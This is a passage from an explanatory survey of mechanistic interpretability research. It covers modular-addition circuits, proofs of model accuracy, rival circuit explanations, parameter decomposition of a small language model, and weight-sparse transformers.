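| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Each frequency gives a different pair of wrong answers a fairly high score, so the total separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly than either frequency alone. Combining frequencies matters more with 113 numbers, because any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

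### The evidence for the circle

The first clue was a regularity in the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial strength, and the rest of the network used only five of those. They took the transform across the input numbers, whose meaning is fixed, so rotating the residual stream would not change this result. The matrix from the neurons to the logits was also within about 0.55% of a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

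The formula also fits the outputs. The network produces about 1.4 million logits over all possible inputs, and a sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, accounts for 95% of their variance.

Ablations gave stronger evidence, because they tested whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the formula leaves out were slightly harmful. When the team removed the ten wave directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. The account of individual neurons was less complete. A single-frequency formula fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and substituting it for those neurons raised the loss by only 3%.

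The account also helped to explain grokking. The team measured the loss at earlier stages of training using only the five frequencies, and it began to fall long before the network improved on unseen pairs. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came afterwards, while weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, was removing what the network had memorised. Barez and colleagues still regard grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. But researchers must know the finished mechanism to use these measures, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a jump would come.

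### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and reported that similar networks use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention. Constant attention can add the vectors for the two inputs but can't perform the multiplication that the clock requires. Both kinds of network learned to get every sum right.

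According to Zhong and colleagues, the networks with constant attention take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. In the example modulo 5, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies at an angle of 252°, 81% of the way from the centre to the edge. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, 2, and its midpoint is on the opposite edge, at 72°. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, is on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The lines cut the circle into slices, so the team called the procedure the pizza. It uses absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

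The two procedures give the logits different formulas:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.81 for 3 + 4 and only 0.31 for 0 + 2. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and does not identify any line. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that some work well for pairs that others handle poorly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in such a network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a network they classed as a clock.

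They found the extra factor in the outputs as well. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of a network with constant attention, and the clock formula about 75%. As they gradually restored ordinary attention, networks shifted from the pizza to the clock, apparently with some hybrids in between. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

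### A common description

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

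A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, so the networks use a looser method. Each neuron is active for a range of neighbouring numbers on its circle, including the right answer. Different frequencies put different numbers next to each other, and the right answer is the number that all the ranges share. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs over a wide range of moduli.

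This description covers more networks partly because it is less specific. It leaves out how a network combines the two angles, which is where the clock and the pizza differ.

A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), addressed that point by examining all the neurons of one frequency together, in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed almost the same flat disc, as the pizza explanation predicts. Across 703 trained models, networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention again differed only slightly, though the difference was statistically detectable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

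If they are right, the original account had the correct frequencies and final cosine but the wrong step in the middle. Their result still has to fit with the output differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, offer a possible reason for these differences. They found that pizza networks use extra circles with doubled frequencies, which help where the midpoint is close to the centre. This makes a pizza network's outputs look more like a clock's.

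Yip and colleagues also explained what the MLP does in pizza networks, which earlier work had established only by trying all the inputs. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, shifted by an angle φ of its own, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

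ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the result is the cosine that peaks at the right answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubling of the shift in networks without attention. They describe the neurons as noisy voters whose errors cancel out. They also prove, for the networks they analyse, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) found a case where a neuron trained alone does not settle on one frequency, so the result does not hold in every setting.

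### Testing an explanation by the proof it allows

A common standard for explanations would make these disputes easier to settle. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate. The longest proof is brute force, which means running the network on every input and counting the right answers.

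Modular addition shows how an explanation could make it easier to check a network's answers. Checking the network that adds modulo 113 by brute force takes 12,769 runs, one for each pair of inputs. If its logits followed the cosine formula exactly, they would depend only on a + b − c, and checking 113 values would cover every case. The real logits deviate from the formula, but if none deviates by more than some amount e, the right answer still has the highest logit wherever the formula puts it more than 2e above every other answer. The hard part is finding e without running the network on every input.

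Gross and colleagues tried the idea on a simpler task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copy what they attend to. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The team wrote 102 kinds of proof, of which three show the trade-off:

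| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force) | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths and how attention ranks the numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing the paths makes the second proof much shorter, because it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

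A proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, which makes it a stricter test than ablation, and sometimes too strict. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the combined error was small in practice, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. The result also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick, the third proof in the table guarantees only 34.9%.

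The method has nevertheless helped judge between rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either. Using their own explanation, which draws on both, they produced a proof that was three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Their failure with the earlier explanations is weaker evidence than this success, because someone else might have found a better proof from one of them.

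Yip and colleagues applied the test to modular addition. They treated the MLP as an approximate integral, which let them bound its error without trying every pair of inputs. However, the test does not rule out two different explanations that each allow a short proof.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Clock and pizza networks might have learned different things. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether even a single network has only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

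They first looked for circuits by testing every part of the network that could run on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count every activation above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 0.7. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons can also be read consistently. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

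Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

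As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem of multiple explanations.

The criteria were loose in some ways. For example, a perfect circuit with a useless connection added counts as another perfect circuit. But choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard could require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

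### Different circuits for the same job in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten others and then the first five again, and the model was supposed to copy the sixth word next. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one frequency band, ranging from common to rare. A fifth condition mixed the bands.

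The team used an automatic search that tests the connections between a model's components and drops each one that has little effect on the predictions when removed, as measured by KL divergence. In the largest model, a typical search kept about 2.6% of the 80,581 connections. Three searches for each condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

Circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rarer words were larger, but these differences are weak evidence that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. Connections that the search had found for only one band also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many circuits that do the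 same job, and a smaller study of subject–verb agreement suggested the same.

Their tests can detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure. The negative result for copying is limited because the tests could miss very small effects and did not cover differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

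The way researchers score a circuit can hide the problem. Most studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raises a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Is it enough for rivals to agree on function?

One could reply that the choice between explanations does not matter if they all predict the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point to a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The reply also applies to the Pythia models if the question is whether rare words need their own mechanism, because the circuits all support the same answer.

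Rival explanations can predict the same outputs from a network but different effects of changing it. The networks that Zhong and colleagues classed as clocks and pizzas gave the same answer to every sum. But when the team kept only one circle, the pizza's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, whereas the clock's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Someone who mistook the pizza for a clock would have predicted every answer of the intact network correctly but been wrong about the altered one. To count as equivalent, explanations therefore need to agree about the effects of changes as well as about ordinary outputs.

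Agreement between two explanations is also hard to establish. Gross and colleagues could feasibly try every case only for inputs of up to four numbers, and nobody can try every possible prompt on a language model. Two explanations that agree on every prompt tested may differ on others.

Even complete agreement would leave some questions open. For example, circuit evidence submitted to a regulator could mislead. If a circuit reproduces a decision without using the applicant's age, the model may still have used age, since another circuit that fits equally well might include it.

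## A 67-million-parameter model split into about 10,000 parts

Méloux and colleagues suggested narrowing the choice between rival circuits by testing what an explanation leaves out. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple parts, includes such a test in the search for an explanation. Parts count as irrelevant to a prediction only if the prediction stays the same no matter which combination of them is removed.

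Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first version, made each part as large as the whole network, so it needed too much memory for anything but toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) used much smaller parts and tested them with random removals. In May 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in which Braun and colleagues also search for the most damaging removals. They were the first to decompose a full language model in this way.

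### A matrix as a sum of rank-one parts

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is built from two vectors, a write direction u and a read direction v, by multiplying each entry of u by each entry of v. If u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), the matrix has the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Multiplying this matrix by an input gives u scaled by the input's dot product with v. The input (0, 1) has a dot product of 3 with v, so the output is (6, 3). The input (3, −1) has a dot product of 0 with v, so the output is zero.

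Adding a second part with u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0) gives a matrix with the rows (2, 6) and (2, 3). Although this matrix has no zeros, only the first part contributes to the output for the input (0, 1). For the input (3, −1), only the second part contributes, and the output is (0, 3).

Splitting the same matrix by rows also gives two rank-one matrices, one with the rows (2, 6) and (0, 0) and the other with (0, 0) and (2, 3). With this split, the input (0, 1) needs both parts. If a model mostly received these two inputs, the first split would describe its computation using fewer parts at a time. VPD looks for splits like that. It can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

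### Four demands on the parts

Braun and colleagues train the parts to meet four demands, using five loss terms:

| Demand | Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | Delta-L2 | The size of a leftover matrix that holds any difference |
| Each input needs few parts | Importance minimality | The number of needed parts |
| Any set that includes the needed parts is enough | Stochastic and adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the prediction after random and adversarial removals |
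| Each part is simple | Frequency minimality, plus the rank-one form | Parts that many inputs need |

A second network, which trains alongside the parts, reads the model's activations and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The training procedure then multiplies each part by a factor

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. With an importance of 0.4 and r = 0.5, the factor is 0.7. The reconstruction losses measure the KL divergence between the original prediction and the prediction with these factors in place. Importance minimality pushes every g down, so a part should keep a high importance only where its removal would change the prediction.

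The frequency term is there because one rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated computations. Braun and colleagues noticed parts that seemed to do one job when the dot product with the input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a part in two would not reduce the number of parts that any input needs, so importance minimality does not encourage the split. For each part, the frequency term multiplies n, the number of positions that need the part, by log₂(1 + n). A part that 8 positions need gives 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Splitting it into two parts that 4 positions each need lowers the total to about 18.6. The team arrived at this formula largely by trial and error and is not confident that it is the best choice.

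### Why any combination must be removable

Suppose part A raises a logit by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded parts at once could classify both as unneeded. But removing only one changes the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as needed. In the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues, position similarly affected a feature through two routes that almost cancelled.

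The strict test also rules out cheating by inventing a separate part for every training text, choosing it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and declaring it unneeded everywhere else. With all the other parts removed, this decomposition would match the model perfectly on its training texts but contain no information about how the model works. It would fail the strict test because leaving some of the supposedly unneeded parts in place would change the output.

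If the demand holds, explanations of single prompts can also be merged. When one set of parts accounts for the prediction on one prompt and a second set accounts for the prediction on another, the two sets together must still give the right prediction on both. In principle, researchers could combine explanations of individual prompts into an explanation of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model.

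Nobody can try every combination of removals, and random ones miss the worst cases. Suppose 5,000 unneeded parts each raise a logit by 0.001 and another 5,000 each lower it by 0.001. Removing a random half of them typically shifts the logit by about 0.05, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 5,000 that lower it raises the logit by 5. VPD searches for these worst cases by repeatedly adjusting the removals in whatever direction increases the KL divergence. When Braun and colleagues trained a decomposition without this search, they could find removals that made its predictions worse than random.

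The same example shows how the test can be too strict, since each of those parts does almost nothing and only a finely tuned selection of them causes harm. When the team evaluates a decomposition, the search therefore has to use the same removals for every text in a batch, so it is more likely to find faults that affect many inputs than chance effects in one.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

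The model has four layers, each with six attention heads, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Braun and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. These are the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer and the two matrices of each MLP. The team did not decompose the embedding matrix, which holds the remaining weights.

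VPD could use up to 38,912 parts and used 9,972. Each position needs 205 of them on average, or 2.1%. The second layer uses the fewest, with 848 parts in total and about 19 per position, while the last layer uses 3,472 in total and about 92 per position.

This description is no shorter than the original weights. Each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. But it lets a person studying one prediction start with a few hundred parts, many of which have a recognisable role.

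Braun and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text without the leftover matrices:

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random removals | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
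| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly towards the end, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute. With random removals, for example, the model predicts no better than the original did after 26.9% of its training compute. The only comparable figure the team knows of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because it assumes that both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

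The needed parts do worse alone than with a random share of the others. Training does not specifically include running the needed parts alone. Braun and colleagues left this case out on purpose, because a decomposition can easily be trained to score almost perfectly on it without capturing more of the model's computation.

Adversarial removals do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so the removals found after 160 and 320 steps make the model much worse than uniform guessing.

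The decomposition therefore does not meet the third demand if that demand is taken literally. Braun and colleagues say they do not know how robust the decomposition must be for explanations of single prompts to combine into an explanation of the whole model. They suggest asking whether anyone studying or editing the model would realistically make the damaging removals. This standard is sensible for an edit, which involves a few chosen parts, but it gives less assurance about a description of the whole model.

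### Attention parts that span several heads

Researchers have mostly studied attention one head at a time. VPD's parts can span all the heads in a layer, and every query and key part that Braun and colleagues examined in the second layer had weight in more than one head.

One query part and one key part in that layer are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. They interact most strongly when the key comes shortly before the query, which directs attention to the most recent tokens. When the team removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been strongly attending to them. Removing other query parts made no visible difference. Someone looking for a single responsible head would probably have picked the one that puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and overlooked what the other heads contribute.

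The same query part also works with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this key part is needed for 16% of tokens. Together, the two parts direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, with different heads covering different distances. This could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but the team did not trace how later layers use the information.

Another query part responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is usually needed only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier, because two key parts respond to those words. Together, the query and key parts pick out phrases such as "it is" and "there remains", mainly in one head and less strongly in a second. They don't track grammar precisely, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

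### Six parts or 150

Braun and colleagues also searched for the parts behind single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When they tested the chosen parts only by themselves, six were enough to predict "her", and the probability rose to 0.895. The six form two easily understood paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

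But when an adversarial search chose which other parts to leave in place alongside the six, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When the selection process included such removals, it chose 150 parts, and even with all 150 in place, adversarial removals could lower the probability to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever keeps other parts from producing something else.

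Braun and colleagues believe that much of the research on circuits has this problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way. Their own set of 150 parts may be too large, since some of the parts could be there only to preserve the prediction under combinations of removals that never occur in the intact model.

### Making every emoticon look surprised

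If a part has separate read and write directions, changing the write direction should change what the model does in a particular context without affecting other contexts. Braun and colleagues tested this with emoticons. In the third layer they found six parts that respond to characters such as ":" and ";" when these begin an emoticon, but hardly at all when they are ordinary punctuation. They replaced the write direction of one of these parts with one that raises the logit for "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

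They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. After training on 947 examples, LoRA got the same result with fewer side effects, both near the emoticons and elsewhere in the data. After only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The comparison slightly understates what the decomposition contributed, because the team used the emoticon part to find LoRA's training examples.

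The team calls the task cherry-picked, since they chose it because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit is good evidence that this part's read direction recognises emoticons in the original model, but it is not strong evidence for editing by hand when labelled examples are available.

### Comparison with transcoders

Unlike a transcoder, VPD keeps the original architecture and also covers attention. To compare the two on equal terms, Braun and colleagues replaced only the four MLPs, using either transcoders or VPD's needed parts. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did under each of three ways of counting those units.

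That comparison favoured VPD, which is trained on the model's final predictions, whereas the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.18 nats when tested under the same conditions they were trained in, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

Some of these transcoders were trained on the original model's residual stream, and others on a stream that included the errors of earlier transcoders. Testing each kind on the other's stream raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5 nats. The transcoders trained on the stream with errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which improves the prediction but misrepresents what each MLP does. VPD's results hardly depended on which stream was used.

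VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When the team gave VPD between half and four times its usual capacity, it always used 6,500 to 7,000 parts. (The team defined "in use" differently here than for the 9,972, but the two definitions do not explain why this count is lower.)

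A second test compared dictionaries of different sizes directly. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features closely resembled more than one feature in a larger transcoder, compared with only 2.7% of the parts in a small VPD decomposition that resembled more than one part in a large one. This is weaker evidence than the stable count, because parts from different VPD runs often do not resemble each other much.

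### How much of the result comes from the method

A procedure that rewards a small number of rarely used, rank-one parts will tend to produce them whether or not the model is organised that way. One check is to repeat the decomposition from a different random start. Braun and colleagues matched each part with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole parts it was 0.28. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained to match each layer's output, but 0.44 when trained on final predictions.

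Some of this disagreement may be harmless. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out that a mechanism may need more than one rank-one matrix, and that its division into parts is then arbitrary. For example, a two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of a part that reads and writes (1, 0) and a part that reads and writes (0, 1), but the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) work equally well. Grouping related parts should remove this kind of disagreement, but when Braun and colleagues grouped them, the similarity between runs was still only 0.32. They had not tuned the grouping carefully, and they suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

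The finding that a position needs about 205 parts also depends on the network that assigns the importances, which nobody has interpreted. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it can use the text after a position as well as the text before it. Adversarial removals limit how far this network could improve the predictions just by switching parts on and off, but they are a weak safeguard if the decomposition withstands only short searches.

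The number of parts also depends on the data used for the decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same four-layer model with only two prompts as their target, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They found 77 parts, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. The number can be smaller because parts that always act together on a narrow set of prompts can merge into one.

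A better test of whether the parts belong to the original model is to change that model in ways the decomposition was not trained for. The emoticon edit is one example, and Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding one on a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its embeddings. The model normally completes the prompts for "numpy" and "pandas" with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd". In each of two matrices, they took one part specific to each prompt and swapped the two parts' write directions, after adjusting their strength. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", including inside ordinary code. Its predictions for most other tokens changed by less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence, and it still used "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. They tried only these two swaps, so they did not select a success from many failures.

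The objection is therefore stronger against the full list of parts than against parts that have passed a test like this. A different run could divide much of the model differently, but an arbitrary division probably wouldn't predict the result of such an exchange.

### Decomposing larger models

Vigouroux and Sharkey extended the method to the 12-layer model by decomposing only what the chosen inputs use. Everything else goes into one large leftover component in each matrix. This component stays on for ordinary text, but on the chosen inputs an adversarial search can remove it, so the small parts have to produce those predictions without it. When the team trained on only the two prompts, with no leftover components, the small parts still reproduced the right completions, but removing those parts disrupted the model on other text.

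They also used the method to extract the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 parts. A model made of these parts alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 nats on each of the other languages tested. On English, it mostly predicted "the".

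A decomposition can miss backup mechanisms, because a method that favours few parts tends to keep one mechanism and drop another that does the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate ways, and their method missed many of the parts involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone who used such a decomposition to delete dangerous knowledge from a model could leave a working copy behind.

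*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a larger model, Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, but decomposes only one of its matrices, an attention output matrix in layer 17. The method ties each part to a feature of the model's activations, so the same sparse code describes the residual stream and determines which parts are active. It trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's output, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers.

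To test whether the parts were readable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four examples that activated one part and a fifth that belonged to another, and had it pick the odd one out. It picked correctly 57% of the time for their method and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. They also removed parts linked to a chosen feature. With their method, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts. With VPD it was 0.9 times as concentrated, so removing the linked parts was no more targeted than removing random ones.

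VPD's poor results may partly reflect how Cao and colleagues set it up, since Braun and colleagues warn that it usually needs extensive tuning for each new model. A transcoder, reinterpreted as a decomposition of the matrix, scored 60% on readability, about the same as the new method, but its edits were less selective. Cao and colleagues also used the new method to decompose a whole smaller model, GPT-2 small, splitting all 72 matrices into 442,368 parts. Removing one query part and one key part largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head that earlier research had linked to tracking repeated names.

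Unlike VPD, Cao and colleagues' method does not require that the parts add up to the original weights or that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. They tested loss terms for both requirements and found mixed or harmful effects on their scores. But those scores measure how easy the parts are to label and how selectively they can be edited. A part can score well on both even if the rest of the description omits computation that the model depends on, as the six parts behind "her" did.

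## Models trained with most of their weights at zero

The methods described so far start with a finished model and look for simple parts in it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models at OpenAI whose weights might be simple enough to follow. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, which left fewer connections to explain.

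### Training and pruning

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, trained only on Python code. After every training step, the team kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough to be kept. The team also limited nonzero activations to a quarter of the total at each point in the model.

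With so few nonzero weights, a model can't easily spread one feature over many entries of the residual stream, because a neuron needs a separate weight for every entry it reads. Sparsity also rules out many ways of rewriting the model with different weights but the same outputs, because rotating the residual stream would fill in most of the zeros. It is therefore reasonable to examine the individual entries of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels.

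The model keeps one dense component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens (about 4.2 million entries). The table adds to the logits based on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, an automatic search removes as many nodes as it can while keeping the loss at 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. A node is a neuron, a single entry of a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel. The search removes a node by freezing its activation at its average over the training text. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes, and the team measured readability mainly by counting these edges.

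### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

It begins with two neurons in the first MLP. One is positive for both single and double opening quotation marks, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. Each neuron writes to its own channel.

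Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first channel for its key and the second for its value. Its query at the last position is nearly constant, so the head attends to the position with a large key, which is the opening mark. It copies the mark's type to the last position. A positive value raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative value raises the logit for a single one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens each get 0. The head then gives the mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%, of its attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for every other token, the head's output is 0.94 or −0.94, and its sign determines the answer.

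According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), this circuit still works without the rest of the model, and removing its few edges makes the model fail at the task. The explanation covers only part of what the components do. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

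### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head attends evenly to the text, so it outputs the average of a signal that marks open brackets. If that average is high, a later head signals that the list is inside another list and needs two closing brackets.

This method has a weakness, because an average falls as the text gets longer. If two open brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to leave out the second bracket at the end of a long nested list, and the full, unpruned model did. They could also make it close a simple list twice by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

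These successes are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they come from the whole model on inputs that the search had not used. But each of the three circuits that the team studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had to merge some redundant parts of this one by hand.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

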